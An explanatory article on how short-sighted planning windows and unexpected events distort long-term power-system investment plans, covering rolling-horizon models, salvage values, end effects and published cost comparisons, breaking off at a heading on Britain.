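# Short-Sighted Decisions and Disruptive Events in Long-Term Power-System Planning

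## What a long-term power plan decides and how it can be short-sighted

Long-term power-system planners decide which power stations, storage and transmission lines a country or region will need over the coming decades, and when to start building them. Most of this equipment takes years to build and then runs for decades, from about 25 years for a wind or solar farm to about 60 for a nuclear station. A planner in 2026 is therefore choosing much of the system that people will use in 2050, based on guesses about fuel prices, demand, technology and law.

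### The decisions and who makes them

A long-term power plan decides how much of each kind of generation and storage to add, where to put it, and which lines should connect it. Great Britain divides these decisions between two plans. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, is preparing one for 2030 to 2050 that covers the type, quantity and zone of generation and storage. A separate network plan then determines the transmission lines, according to NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) FAQs*. Australia's market operator produces a single plan every two years for generation, storage and the network, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's (AER) *Review report* (2026).

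However the work is divided, the parts of a plan depend on one another. *Transmission Expansion and Energy Storage Planning under Great Britain's Uncertain Energy Transition* (2026) compared four planning strategies and found that, with no new transmission, about 245 terawatt-hours of demand would go unmet over the period studied, at a cost of £2,448 billion. The cost figure is less informative than it looks, because it implies a flat penalty of £10,000 for every megawatt-hour not supplied and because nobody proposes building no new lines. Still, the size of the shortfall is a good reason not to plan power stations first and assume that the transmission lines will follow.

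Countries differ more in who makes these decisions than in what is decided. In some, a ministry or state company plans and builds nearly everything. In others, a regulated utility, a local monopoly whose prices a public authority controls, proposes investments and recovers the approved costs from its customers. Liberalised markets leave power stations to private investors and lines to network companies. Britain mixes these arrangements. NESO prepares six possible pathways, the Energy Secretary picks one for public consultation, and private companies do the building, so a plan that investors find unprofitable will not be built. NESO's chief operating officer told readers of Transport and Energy that markets will go on delivering generation. The state steers them partly through auctions, the latest of which secured 201 renewable projects totalling 14.7 gigawatts, according to the Department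 for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The UK's clean electrification roadmap* (2026).

### Why timing matters

If equipment arrived at once, or if its owners could return it for a refund, planners could simply wait and see. Neither is true.

Lead time is the gap between the decision to build something and the day it first runs. New grid infrastructure often takes 5 to 15 years, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link*. Permits cause most of the delay, but equipment is scarce too. In a survey for the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), industry firms reported waits of two to three years for cables, up to four for large transformers and more than five for direct-current cables. Some new sources of generation take only a few years to build, so they can easily be ready before the grid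 can connect them. In 2024 the IEA counted 1,650 gigawatts of solar and wind projects at an advanced stage that were still waiting for a grid connection.

Most of the spending is also irreversible. An owner can sell a gas turbine second-hand at a loss, but nobody can move a dam or a reactor's foundations. This produces lock-in. A new plant has to earn back its construction cost as well as its running cost, whereas an existing plant is worth keeping as long as it covers its running cost. A plant that should never have been built can therefore be worth keeping for decades, in place of a better one that might have been built. *Optimal power expansion planning under uncertainty in sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) found that Zimbabwe's long-term path was sensitive to the assumed economic life and running cost of its existing coal plants.

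Sometimes the old plant can't compete even then and becomes a stranded asset, equipment that stops earning its cost before the end of its working life. Imperial College London's *Don't wait for a unicorn* gives the example of gas plants and pipelines that a country builds while waiting for a better technology and then leaves idle when it arrives.

### The planning problem in one formula

Planners usually put the problem to a capacity expansion model, an optimisation model that chooses which plants, storage and lines to build, and when, to meet demand at least total cost. In compact form:

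$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\ & \sum_m \frac{\mathrm{CAPEX}_m+\mathrm{OPEX}_m}{(1+d)^{\,m-m_0}} && \text{total system cost}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i g_{i,m,t}+u_{m,t}=D_{m,t} && \text{supply meets demand}\\
& \sum_i c_i K_{i,m}\ \ge\ (1+r)\,P_m && \text{reserve margin}\\
& x_{i,m}\le B_{i,m} && \text{build-rate limit}\\
& \sum_{i,t} e_i\, g_{i,m,t}\le E_m && \text{emission limit}
\end{aligned}
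$$

The top line adds up the cost of new equipment (CAPEX) and of running the system (OPEX), including a penalty for unmet demand *u*, over all years *m*. The denominator discounts later costs back to the starting year *m*₀. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which €1,000 spent forty years ahead counts as €142 at a discount rate *d* of 5%, and as €22 at 10%.

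The plan must satisfy five constraints. In every hour *t*, the output *g* of all technologies *i*, plus any unmet demand, must equal demand *D*; storage counts as negative output while it charges. Capacity *K*, scaled by the share *c* that operators can count on at the peak, must exceed peak demand *P* by a safety margin *r*. New capacity *x* of each technology cannot exceed *B*, the most that can be added in the period. Emissions, at a rate *e* per unit of output, must stay under the limit *E*. No plant can produce more than its capacity and the weather allow.

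Working models add detail to each line. For example, *Massachusetts' 2026 Clean Peak Standard Recalibration* (2026) tracks battery charge through all 8,760 hours of each model year, and *A Distributed Algorithm for Multi-scale Multi-stage Stochastic Programs* (2021) sets a reserve margin for each region.

Capacity, *K*, links the years. The capacity in any year results from earlier decisions, so a choice made in 2027 changes the costs of every later year. The build-rate limit strengthens this link. If a country can add 3 gigawatts of offshore wind a year and will need 30 more by 2040, it has to start by 2030, even if waiting looks cheaper when each year is considered separately.

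Solving all the years together assumes perfect foresight, meaning the planner knows all conditions over the whole period from the start. Short-sighted, or myopic, planning ignores conditions beyond a window shorter than the period that matters. In the fully myopic case, the window is a single investment period, so the objective no longer includes a sum over years. The planner minimises the cost of that period alone, then plans the next one starting from the plants that already exist. Of the 308 national or larger studies that Ruiz Manuel and colleagues reviewed, 219 used perfect foresight, 35 were myopic, 5 fell in between and 3 compared approaches. The approach was unclear in the other 46.

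### Where short sight comes from

A model's short window is the easiest source of short-sightedness to deal with. Modellers shorten the window to save computing time or to imitate how governments behave. They can lengthen it again if they have the data and computing power.

Politicians and investors may focus on the short term, whatever the model recommends. A minister who approves a line that takes twelve years to finish faces the objections before the next election and leaves the benefits to a successor. *Identifying Dealbreakers and Robust Policies for the Energy Transition Amid Unexpected Events* (Coppitters, Wiest and colleagues, 2025) lists political short-termism among the causes of recent delays. Private investors tend to discount the future more steeply than a public planner would, and they give little weight to revenue that isn't secured by contract. Extending the model from 2040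 to 2070 doesn't change these incentives, but long contracts or a planning body more independent of ministers might.

Planners can also be short-sighted simply because they do not know what will happen. A planner in 2010 with a fifty-year planning window and no electoral pressure would still not have foreseen the tsunami that struck Japan the next year, or its lasting effects on the nuclear industry worldwide.

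An investor who disregards everything after year fifteen may be impatient, or may think that any forecast beyond that point is worthless. It can be hard to tell which from the outside, but the difference matters because a remedy for impatience does little for an investor who lacks reliable forecasts.

### Disruptive events

A disruptive event is a large, lasting change that the plan did not expect. The literature has no settled term for this. Coppitters and colleagues prefer "unexpected events", meaning developments that forecasters largely missed, that depart far from expectations and that last long enough to affect strategy, for example over a five-year phase. They avoid "disruptive" because modelling is needed to find out how much damage an event does. The distinction is useful because an event can be a complete surprise and still barely change the best plan.

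| Kind | Harmful example | Favourable example | Usual onset | Basis for a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A promised reactor design never reaches the market | Battery prices collapse | Years | Weak |
| Fuel and trade | A supplier cuts off gas | New exporters bring prices down | Days to months | Fair for price swings, weak for a cut-off |
| Demand | Consumption jumps after years of stagnation | Efficiency improves faster than expected | Years | Fair for trends, weak for breaks in them |
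| Weather and outages | A storm disables many plants together | Wet years fill hydro reservoirs | Hours to days | Good for single failures, weaker for joint ones |
| Policy and public resistance | A government closes reactors early | Permits come through faster | Months to years | Very weak |

Recent examples often cross categories. Coal use in the United States rose in 2025, when gas prices went up and federal policy slowed the closure of coal plants, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. Electricity consumption in advanced economies is growing again after fifteen years of stagnation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility*. Planners who had assumed that consumption would stay flat would have built too little. In Britain, Holder (2026), in *Miatta Fahnbulleh*, reported in November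 that Energy Secretary Miatta Fahnbulleh had put electrification and lower bills first, casting further doubt on the governing party's pledge of a clean power system by 2030.

A unicorn technology is a hoped-for cheap, clean technology that is not yet available and may never be, which makes it awkward to plan for. Heuberger, Staffell and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Impact of myopic decision-making and disruptive events in power systems planning* that waiting for one that never becomes available could raise cumulative cost by 61%.

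Surprises can also be good. Between Australia's 2024 and 2026 plans, solar and battery costs fell while wind and transmission costs rose, according to ESD News' *Australia’s energy future remains clear*. Studies often leave out good surprises. Coppitters and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only harmful events. This omission favours plans that protect against harmful events over plans that could take advantage of good ones. A surprise that benefits the system can also make particular equipment less useful, as with the idle gas pipelines.

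McCollum, Gambhir and colleagues (2020), in *Energy modellers should explore extremes more systematically in scenarios*, sort extremes partly by speed. Transient events such as freak weather or a financial crash strike within days, months or a few years, while deeper shifts in politics, technology or society build up over years or decades. A sudden event can still have long-lasting effects. A tsunami takes hours, but its effect on nuclear policy can last for decades. Planners can usefully compare the speed of onset with lead time, the time needed to build something new. If demand climbs over eight years, there is time to build a gas plant but perhaps not a transmission line. If a fuel supply stops in a week, only what already exists can help. A cold spell that passes without damage falls outside the definition of a disruptive event, but a sound plan still has to survive it.

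Planners can estimate some probabilities more reliably than others. They have long records of weather and equipment failures, which work well for single failures. The Belfer Center (2025) at Harvard points out that traditional planning assumes components fail independently, whereas a hurricane or wildfire disables many at once. For a trade embargo or a change of government, there is almost no record from which to estimate a probability. Coppitters and colleagues add that standard methods give such events a probability so close to zero that they drop out of the analysis. Whether a planner can trust the probabilities largely determines which decision rules make sense.

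### A long window with the wrong forecast

A planner can look far enough ahead and still be unprepared for surprises, as a made-up example shows. A region needs one power station for twenty years and can choose gas or hydro. The law imposes a heavy carbon charge from year 11. Costs are in billions, without discounting, and neither plant has any value after year 20.

| | Build | Run, years 1–10 | Run, years 11–20, with the charge | Run, years 11–20, without it |
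|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Hydro | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A planner with a ten-year window compares 1.5 for gas with 2.7 for hydro and builds gas. When the charge arrives, running the gas plant for another decade costs 2.0 and replacing it with hydro costs 2.7, so the region keeps the gas plant and pays 3.5 in all. Hydro would have cost 2.9 over the same twenty years, 0.6 less. A planner with a twenty-year window could have avoided this loss, because the charge was already law when the gas plant was chosen.

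Now suppose a new government repeals the charge before it starts. The far-sighted planner has built hydro for 2.9, when gas would have cost 2.0. This mistake costs 0.9, more than the short-sighted one did. A longer window would not have prevented it, because the planner looked twenty years ahead but considered only one possible future.

Perfect foresight assumes both that the planner looks far ahead and that what the planner sees is correct. Studies that use it as a benchmark can therefore mix the effects of a short planning window with those of not knowing what will happen. Coppitters and colleagues took combinations of events in which Belgium could meet its emission limits at tolerable cost under perfect foresight. They then solved the same cases in five-year steps, with each event unknown to the planner until it happened. Only 71% still succeeded. The short window and the planner's ignorance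 together account for the other 29%, but the comparison cannot separate their effects because it includes no planner who looks thirty years ahead and expects the wrong thing.

The African study comes closer to separating them. It estimated the value of adaptive planning, in which later investments respond to conditions as they emerge, separately from the value of perfect information about the future. Adaptive planning was worth more in both systems it modelled. Two systems are too few to support a general rule, but the finding suggests that being able to revise a plan can matter more than having a better forecast.

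Revising a plan helps only with what has not yet been built. NESO will publish a range of capacities for each technology in each zone and update the plan every three years. But network planners will work from a single pathway within those ranges, because they need a definite figure to plan a cable route. NESO also tests the capacities under other assumptions, which provides some protection. Still, if a transmission line takes twelve years to complete, NESO will have revised the plan about four times before the line carries any power.

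## Setting the planning window and valuing plants that outlive it

A planner who expects to revise a plan has to choose how many years each version of the plan covers and how many of those years become binding before the next version replaces it. Modellers represent both choices with a rolling horizon, a procedure that solves one planning window, fixes its first decisions, then moves the window forward and solves again with updated information. The results also depend on the value the model assigns to plants that will still be running when the window ends.

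### Solving the plan one window at a time

Suppose the window is *n* years long and the planner fixes decisions for *m* years at a time, where *m* is no larger than *n*. (Here *m* is a number of years, unlike the year index in the earlier formula.) The procedure has five steps:

1. Start from the plants and lines that already exist and the best forecasts for the next *n* years.
2. Find the cheapest plan for those *n* years, ignoring everything after them.
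3. Fix the investments of the first *m* years and throw the rest of the plan away.
4. Move forward *m* years. Add the new plants to the system, remove those that have reached the end of their lives, and update the forecasts.
5. Solve again, and continue until the fixed decisions cover the whole period.

With a ten-year window and decisions fixed for five years, a plan for 2030 to 2050 takes four rounds, starting in 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2045. The last round must either extend past 2050 or use a five-year window.

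A perfect-foresight model would solve the same twenty years once, with a single set of data. A fully myopic model sets both *n* and *m* to one investment period. *Speed of technological transformations required in Europe to achieve different climate goals* (2021) did this for the European energy system, in five-year steps from 2020 to 2050.

If the modeller leaves the forecasts unchanged in step 4, the only new information in each round is the data for later years that have entered the window, so the rolling run shows the effect of the short window alone. If the modeller also changes the data, for example by cancelling a reactor design that the previous round relied on, the run shows the effects of both the short window and surprise.

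The main practical advantage of a short window is that it leaves computing power for finer detail in time and space. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues compared 181 studies that described their set-up clearly enough. The median perfect-foresight study divided the year into 16 time steps and treated the whole country or continent as one region, while the median study with a shorter window had 2,920 time steps and nine regions. Sixteen steps cannot show much about a windless week in January, so a planner who looks thirty years ahead may end up representing each year poorly. Short windows are also used for operating storage, where they last days or weeks. *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* (2026), for example, uses two-week windows.

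### Constraints that span several windows

Splitting the problem into windows breaks any constraint on a total over the whole period, such as a carbon budget. Suppose a country may emit 300 million tonnes over thirty years and its existing power stations emit 25 million a year. A planner using separate ten-year windows finds that the first decade's 250 million tonnes fit within the budget, and therefore has no reason to build cleaner plants. That leaves 50 million tonnes for the next twenty years, or 2.5 million a year. If clean plants take time to build, the budget may already be impossible to meet.

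*Understanding the vicious cycle of myopic foresight and constrained technology deployment* (2024) describes this danger for Europe, where short-term decisions may miss climate goals and leave substantial overcapacity.

The modeller can give each window its own share of the carbon budget, set a cap for each year, or replace the budget with a carbon price. A perfect-foresight run of the same model is a convenient source for these shares, caps or prices. However, using it gives the supposedly short-sighted planner part of the perfect-foresight solution, so the results will probably understate the cost of short-sighted planning. Modellers who use this source should at least report it.

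Other constraints need similar treatment. A clean-power target for 2050 has no effect on a window that closes in 2040, so the modeller has to add interim targets. A limit on the total carbon dioxide a country can store underground requires tracking the space already used. If the build-rate limit depends on how much the industry built in the previous period, the modeller has to pass that figure from one window to the next.

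### The shortest adequate window

The build-rate limit also sets a minimum length for the planning window. Suppose a system needs 10 gigawatts of clean plant by the end of the third five-year period and can build 4 gigawatts in each period. The planner commits to decisions for one period at a time. Clean plant costs more than running existing plant, so the planner builds none until the target falls within the planning window.

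| Length of window | Built in period 1 | Built in period 2 | Built in period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 0 | 0 | 4 GW | 4 GW |
| Two periods | 0 | 4 GW | 4 GW | 8 GW |
| Three periods | 2 GW | 4 GW | 4 GW | 10 GW |

Only the three-period window meets the target. The two shorter windows miss it even though the planner makes the best possible choice in every round. In practice, the software would report that no solution exists, unless the modeller had allowed a shortfall at a penalty.

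The general rule is simple. Divide the need by the build rate and round up, which here gives *k* = 3 periods of building. A planner who fixes one period at a time needs a window of at least *k* periods. A planner who fixes *m* periods at a time needs

$$
n \ \ge\ k + m - 1
$$

because the target may come into view just after a round of decisions has become binding. With two periods fixed at a time, the safe window in this example is four periods. Lead time comes on top: if a plant first runs one period after the decision to build it, the window has to be one period longer again.

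This is the minimum length and leaves no margin for error. If the industry turns out to add only 3 gigawatts per period, three periods yield 9 gigawatts and the window should have been four periods long. A window that passes the test may still produce an expensive plan. *Myopic decision making in energy system decarbonisation pathways* (Fuso Nerini, Keppo and Strachan, 2017) found in a British case study that short windows could delay strategic investments and considerably raise the cost of meeting climate targets.

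### What happens near the end of the window

Electricity demand continues after a planning window closes, but the model does not account for it. The resulting distortions in investment choices are called end effects. The later a plant is built, the less time it has to earn back its cost before the window closes.

*A Mean Field Game for Capacity Expansion Modeling* (2025) models competing producers who keep adding capacity as long as the revenue before the final date covers the cost. When the modeled period was longer than ten years, investment stopped about 8.5 years before the end. When it was five years, capacity rose briefly, never reached the level that a market without an end date would sustain, and then shrank as plants wore out. The 8.5-year figure depends on the model's parameters, but any model that charges the full cost of a plant and counts only part of its revenue will show something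 similar.

According to Ruiz Manuel and colleagues, end effects tend to favour equipment that is cheap to build and expensive to run, such as gas turbines, and quick fixes such as fitting carbon capture to an existing plant. Wind, solar and especially hydropower lose out, because the owner pays for them mostly at the start and benefits for decades.

The most direct remedy is to run the model well past the last year of interest and discard the results for the extra years. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues point out that holding prices and demand constant after the target year generally reduces the distortion without adding new guesses. Only 15 of the 181 studies reported such an extension. The period covered by the typical study has also been shrinking by about one year with each publication year, though the estimate is uncertain. This is roughly what would happen if modellers kept 2050 as their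 final year while the starting year moved forward. The review covers only academic articles, so government and company plans may be better or worse.

### Salvage value and annuities

Extending the model takes more computing time, so most modellers adjust the price of the plant instead. The two common ways to do this give the same answer when modellers apply them consistently.

An annuity turns the construction cost into equal yearly payments over the plant's life, much like a mortgage. For a plant that costs *I*, lasts *L* years and faces a discount rate *d*, the payment at the end of each year is

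$$
A = I\,\frac{d}{1-(1+d)^{-L}}
$$

and the model counts only the payments that fall inside the window. Salvage value works from the other side. The model charges the full cost at the start and then gives a credit for the working life the plant still has when the window ends. If the plant has run for *n* years by then, the credit, discounted to the year of construction, is

$$
S = I\,\frac{(1+d)^{L-n}-1}{(1+d)^{L}-1}
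$$

Suppose a plant costs 1,000 and lasts 40 years, the planning window is ten years, and the discount rate is 5%. Spreading the cost over the plant's life gives an annuity of 58 a year. The ten payments within the window have a present value of 450, so the window includes 450 of the cost. Subtracting the salvage value, which has a present value of 550, from 1,000 gives the same result. With no correction, the window includes the full 1,000, equivalent to 130 a year for ten years.

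| Treatment of the plant | Charge to the ten-year window | Equivalent yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Annuity over 40 years, or matching salvage value | 450 | 58 |
| Salvage value that falls in a straight line, by 25 a year | 540 | 70 |
| No salvage value | 1,000 | 130 |

If the plant saves 100 a year in fuel, the model builds it under either of the first two treatments but rejects it under the last. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues call the uncorrected method "truncation" and consider it problematic, but report that it is not uncommon.

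A quarter of the plant's life carries 45% of its cost because discounting makes early payments worth more than late ones. At a discount rate of zero, the payments within the window would total 250.

Small differences in the arithmetic can undo the correction:

- The plant's value at the end of year ten is 896 in the money of that year, and only 550 after discounting to the start. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues print a simplified formula that gives the larger figure. A modeller who subtracts it from the construction cost without discounting it first will charge the window 104 instead of 450.
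- An annuity has to run over the plant's whole life. The review also gives a version that spreads the full cost over the years left before the model ends, and prints it without the minus sign in the exponent. With the sign restored, it gives 130 a year in this example, which is the uncorrected charge under another name.
- Payments at the start of each year are slightly smaller, 55.5 instead of 58. Wang and Tejada-Arango (2025), in *Discounting Approaches in Multi-Year Investment Modelling for Energy Systems*, use this convention. Either works if the model sticks to it.
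- Investors often pay more for capital than the rate at which society discounts the future. Wang and Tejada-Arango therefore discount a plant's annuities back to the year of construction at the investor's rate, and use the social rate only for the years before that. If a modeller calculates the annuity at 8% and then discounts every payment at 5%, a plant that costs 1,000 counts as 1,439 over its life.

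Planning only in certain years causes a further error. Most large models make decisions every five or ten years and assume conditions stay the same in between. If a plant has seven years left and the next decision is ten years away, the model may keep it running for three years after it should have closed. Some frameworks count only 70% of its capacity over the ten years, which gets the average right but still includes that capacity after the plant should have closed. Wang and Tejada-Arango add that treating the years in between as copies of the decision year overstates their cost, because the model does not discount them separately.

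A salvage value based on construction cost doesn't account for charges that begin after the planning window. In the earlier gas-or-hydro example, the planner with a ten-year window compared costs of 1.5 for gas and 2.7 for hydro. Crediting each plant with half its construction cost lowers these to 1.0 and 1.45. The planner still chooses gas because the carbon charge doesn't start until year 11.

### When a plant loses its value after the window

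Salvage value rests on the assumption that a plant will remain worth its yearly payment for the rest of its life. *Myopic Optimization Models for Simulation of Investment Decisions* (Poncelet, Delarue and colleagues, 2016) shows how badly this assumption can fail. It models an electricity system based on Belgium's, in which the nuclear plants close between 2022 and 2026 and must be replaced. The carbon price rises from €10 a tonne in 2020 to €40 in 2030, and by €20 each decade after that.

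One version of the model optimised the whole period from 2020 to 2075 with perfect foresight. The other had a ten-year window, revised its plan every five years and included a salvage value. The perfect-foresight version replaced the nuclear plants mostly with gas. The ten-year version built a large fleet of new coal plants, and its greenhouse gas emissions over the period were almost 35% higher.

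Surprisingly, the coal plants' yearly profits (revenue minus operating costs) were already falling steeply within the short-sighted planner's ten-year window, as carbon became more expensive and newer gas plants entered the market. But the model builds a plant whenever its profits inside the window cover its yearly payments over the same period. This rule amounts to assuming that the average profit of those ten years will continue, even though profits are falling.

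Suppose the plant that costs 1,000 earns 90 in its first year and 5 less every year after that. Its discounted profits over the ten-year window are 537, more than the 450 of its cost that the model counts in that window, so the model builds it. If the decline continues, profits reach zero in year 19. By then the plant has earned 631 in discounted terms, and the owner has lost 369.

The modeller could have avoided this loss simply by assuming that the profit of the window's last year, here 45, continues for the remaining thirty years, instead of assuming that the plant keeps its value on paper. The discounted total is then 961, less than the plant's cost, so the model does not select it. This assumption is still a guess, and it would undervalue a plant whose profits were about to rise, but it at least uses the latest information the planner has.

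Salvage value also helps explain why the error was to choose coal. In the Belgian data, coal capacity cost about €1,700 per kilowatt to build, and efficient gas capacity cost €860. Without salvage value, a ten-year window would have counted the full €840 difference against coal. With salvage value and a 5% discount rate, the difference shrinks to about €330. The correction removes an unfair penalty on expensive, long-lived plants, but it gives the same benefit to plants with poor prospects.

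Poncelet and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 35%. Their study was meant to explain how such models make decisions, and it assumes that Belgium trades no electricity with its neighbours. The perfect-foresight run isn't a realistic account of investors either. Hardly any private company would have built its gas plants for 2030, which barely covered their costs at first and faced ten to fifteen years of falling profits. The model built them because it took into account a jump in their value after 2045.

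*Which model features matter?* (2020) supports the general finding. It compared short-sighted and perfect-foresight versions of power-market models over 2015 to 2050. The versions behaved similarly in the base case and when the carbon price was higher, but when the price rose slowly, a short-sighted model used coal to meet 10 to 20% of demand from 2035 onward. A steep rise deters investment in coal because it occurs within the planning window, while a slow rise reduces a plant's profits mostly after the window ends. Gradual trends may therefore need a longer window than sudden changes announced in advance.

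Ten years is a plausible guess at how far ahead investors look. For *Myopic Optimisation of Generation and Storage Investment for Long-Term Electricity System Planning*, Groenewoud (2022) interviewed electricity investors. Those without their own market models bought estimates for the next 10 to 15 years from consultants, built a low, a medium and a high case, and invested if the worst case was acceptable. Investors this cautious are unlikely to assume that profits that fall for ten years will then level off at their average for that period.

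### Discounting distant years more heavily

With a fixed ten-year planning window, year ten counts almost as much as year nine, but year eleven counts for nothing. Real decision-makers do consider year eleven, but they care less about it than about earlier years. In *How can energy system models align with the real-world tragedy of the horizon?*, Koutsandreas and Keppo (2026) built this declining concern into a model of the Greek power sector.

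Their planner sees every year up to 2070, but the discount rate rises with distance. A cost *t* years ahead has the weight

$$
w_t = \frac{1}{(1+r_t)^{t}}
$$

where the rate *r* is itself larger for more distant years. A cost 15 years away counts for 48% of its value at a rate of 5%, but for only 6% at 20%. The planner draws up a plan for the whole period, carries out the first year, moves forward one year and plans again. The rates move forward too, so a year that was once distant gradually gains weight.

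As a result, plans change even without new information. Suppose a planner can pay 100 for wind farms in year 10 or 150 for a late rush in year 15, and discounts costs ten years away at 10% a year and costs fifteen years away at 20%. Today the discounted costs are 39 and 10, so the planner decides to wait. In year 10, the wind farms cost 100 immediately, while the rush is five years away and is discounted at only 5%, which makes its discounted cost 118. The planner now prefers to build the wind farms. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

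Koutsandreas and Keppo tried two curves for the rising rate and compared both with an ordinary plan at a constant 5%. They also tried two climate policies: a carbon price derived from the ordinary plan's emissions, and a carbon budget equal to that plan's total emissions. All cases included a phase-out of lignite, Greece's domestic coal, so the main choice was between gas and renewables.

| | Logarithmic curve | Exponential curve |
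|---|---|---|
| How the discount rate changes with distance | Jumps early, then levels off | Rises slowly at first, then faster |
| Distance beyond which costs hardly count | About 15 years | About 30 years |
| Result with a carbon price | Gas keeps a significant role in 2050, wind comes too late, and costs stay well above the ordinary plan | Early plans contain up to ten times as much gas power for 2050 as Greece finally uses; later revisions correct most of this |
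| Result with a carbon budget | Close to the ordinary plan | Closer still |

Under the exponential curve, annual revision worked well. From about 2030 the planner could see the rest of the period clearly enough, and further revisions saved little. Under the logarithmic curve, the planner put off wind power for so long that the country could no longer build it fast enough. Regular reviews can therefore correct a mild bias, but they may come too late to correct a strong one.

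The carbon budget worked much better than the carbon price, partly because discounting shrinks future carbon payments until they hardly matter, while the model rejects any plan that exceeds the budget, however distant the breach. Here the budget kept the plan on course because every annual plan had to satisfy it through 2070, even though a carbon budget is the constraint most likely to fail in a rolling horizon with short windows. The model doesn't account for the possibility that governments will abandon a budget their predecessors set.

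The two curves are illustrations. Koutsandreas and Keppo did not estimate them from Greek decisions or claim that either describes real planners. They also did not model lead times explicitly, but they checked whether this mattered by looking at how plans changed in the five years before selected dates. Most revisions added solar and wind farms, which are relatively quick to build, and few cancelled earlier projects. Some added geothermal and biomass plants that might not have been ready in time. Yearly revisions would probably be less realistic in a country that depends on nuclear plants or long transmission lines.

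A planner has little reason to copy this bias when choosing investments. The approach is more useful for predicting what a government or investor will do with a plan after it is published. It also handles the last years of the plan carefully, by running the model to 2070 but reporting results only to 2050.

### Checks that reveal a badly set window

A reader who receives a finished plan can ask for most of these checks without rerunning the model.

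- **Lengthen the window and see whether the first decisions change.** Later decisions matter less, because the planner will revisit them. *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling* (2025) automates such a search for storage by testing one window length after another. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) looks instead for the length beyond which a battery's profit stops rising. One unchanged result isn't enough. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues give an example in which the better of two options keeps switching as the window grows, and settles only at about 17 years with a 3% discount rate. With no discounting, it never settles.

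- **Compare the window with the time needed to build.** It should cover the build-up of the slowest important technology, its lead time and the interval between revisions. If a technology reaches its build-rate limit in every late period and the plan still misses its target, the planner probably started too late.

- **Plot new capacity year by year.** A drop in investment near the final date, or a sudden preference for gas turbines, suggests an end effect. Running the model for another ten or twenty years should make it disappear.

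- **Work out the yearly charge for one long-lived plant.** For a plant that costs 1,000, lasts 40 years and faces a 5% discount rate, the answer should be close to 58. If it depends on how many years the model has left, the salvage value is missing or wrong.

- **Compare each new plant's profit in the last year of the window with its yearly charge.** A plant that no longer covers the charge by then depends on its salvage value. Solve again with that value cut in half. If the plant drops out of the plan, someone should explain why it will still be worth having in year 11.

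- **Move the end of the window by one year.** Groenewoud shows how a plant's estimated value can change when a competitor closes just after the last year the investor considers. This is a particular risk in models that forecast a single future year and assume that all later years will resemble it.

- **Check how much of any long-term budget the first window uses.** Spending most of a thirty-year carbon budget in ten years may be the right choice, but the plan should show how the remaining twenty years can work.

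- **Compare the total cost with that of a perfect-foresight run.** With the same data, constraints and treatment of leftover plants, the rolling plan can cost the same or more, never less. If it comes out cheaper, the two runs are solving different problems, and the difference between their costs does not measure short sight.

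## Measuring what short sight costs

Researchers compare a rolling plan with a perfect-foresight run both to expose faulty arithmetic and to estimate what short sight costs. Some have also tested whether real investors are short-sighted and what a government could do about it.

### The paired test

In a paired test, a researcher runs one capacity expansion model twice on identical data, once with perfect foresight and once with a rolling horizon, so any difference in the results comes from the length of the window. If *C*ₚ is the total system cost with perfect foresight and *C*ₛ is the cost of what the short-sighted planner actually builds and runs, the relative cost of short sight is

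$$
\frac{C_S-C_P}{C_P}
$$

The two runs can also differ in emissions, in how much equipment ends up idle, and in whether the plan meets its targets. Cost alone can mislead, since a short-sighted plan may look cheap simply because it exceeds its emission limit. Discounting also hides some of the waste by shrinking costs that come late in the period.

Keppo and Strubegger (2010), in *Short term decisions for long term problems*, ran an early test of this kind on a model of the world's energy system. They compared a run that planned the whole century to 2100 at once with a run that planned 30 years ahead and revised the plan every ten. Neither run had a climate target. The preprint, *Implications of Limited Foresight and Sequential Decision Making for Long-term Energy System* (2009), reports that the short-sighted run relied on cheap oil and gas for longer and built nuclear and large solar plants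 more slowly. These alternatives were not ready when the cheap oil and gas ran out, so coal replaced them. By 2100, the short-sighted run had over 50% higher annual coal use and about 20% higher greenhouse gas emissions.

Regular revision prevented a larger error. In 2050 the short-sighted planner expected to use 244 exajoules of oil a year in 2070 (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules). By 2070 its planning horizon reached the end of the century, and it used 162 exajoules, close to the 174 in the perfect-foresight run. Revision could not make up for the nuclear plants that the short-sighted planner had not started, and in 2100 the farsighted planner still produced almost 40% more nuclear power than the short-sighted one.

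### When short sight costs little

A short window does not always lead to a worse plan. *Time Step vs. Dynamic Optimization of Generation-Capacity-Expansion Programs of Power Systems* (Levin, Tishler and Zahavi, 1983) derives conditions under which planning a thermal power system one step at a time gives exactly the same solution as planning all the years together. In *EU carbon prices signal high policy credibility and farsighted actors* (2024), Sitarz, Pahle and colleagues also got identical results from short-sighted and farsighted versions of a European electricity model when they switched off the carbon market and held technology prices constant.

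This is probably because a plant that earns its yearly charge inside the window will go on earning it afterwards if conditions stay the same, so a planner loses nothing by ignoring the later years. Short sight becomes expensive when something beyond the window should change what gets built today, such as a rising carbon price or a target that the industry cannot meet at the last minute.

Short-sighted planning can still add little to costs. In *Which model features matter?*, planners who saw one five-year period at a time paid 1.0% more than farsighted ones in one model of the European power market and 1.6% more in another. The extra cost was still only 2.3% and 2.5% when the carbon price rose slowly, the case in which one short-sighted planner went back to coal.

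These planners faced a carbon price but no emission limit, which helps explain the low figures. A planner who faces only a price can emit more and pay for it, instead of taking the expensive emergency measures that a limit may require.

The short-sighted planners in these models also built onshore wind farms earlier than the farsighted planners did. The best sites were limited, and the farsighted planners kept them free until more efficient turbines arrived in 2040. That result depends on turbines improving whether or not anyone buys them in the meantime, which is doubtful. Still, it shows that short sight can cause a planner to build too soon as well as too late.

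### Britain: £104 billion or £504 billion

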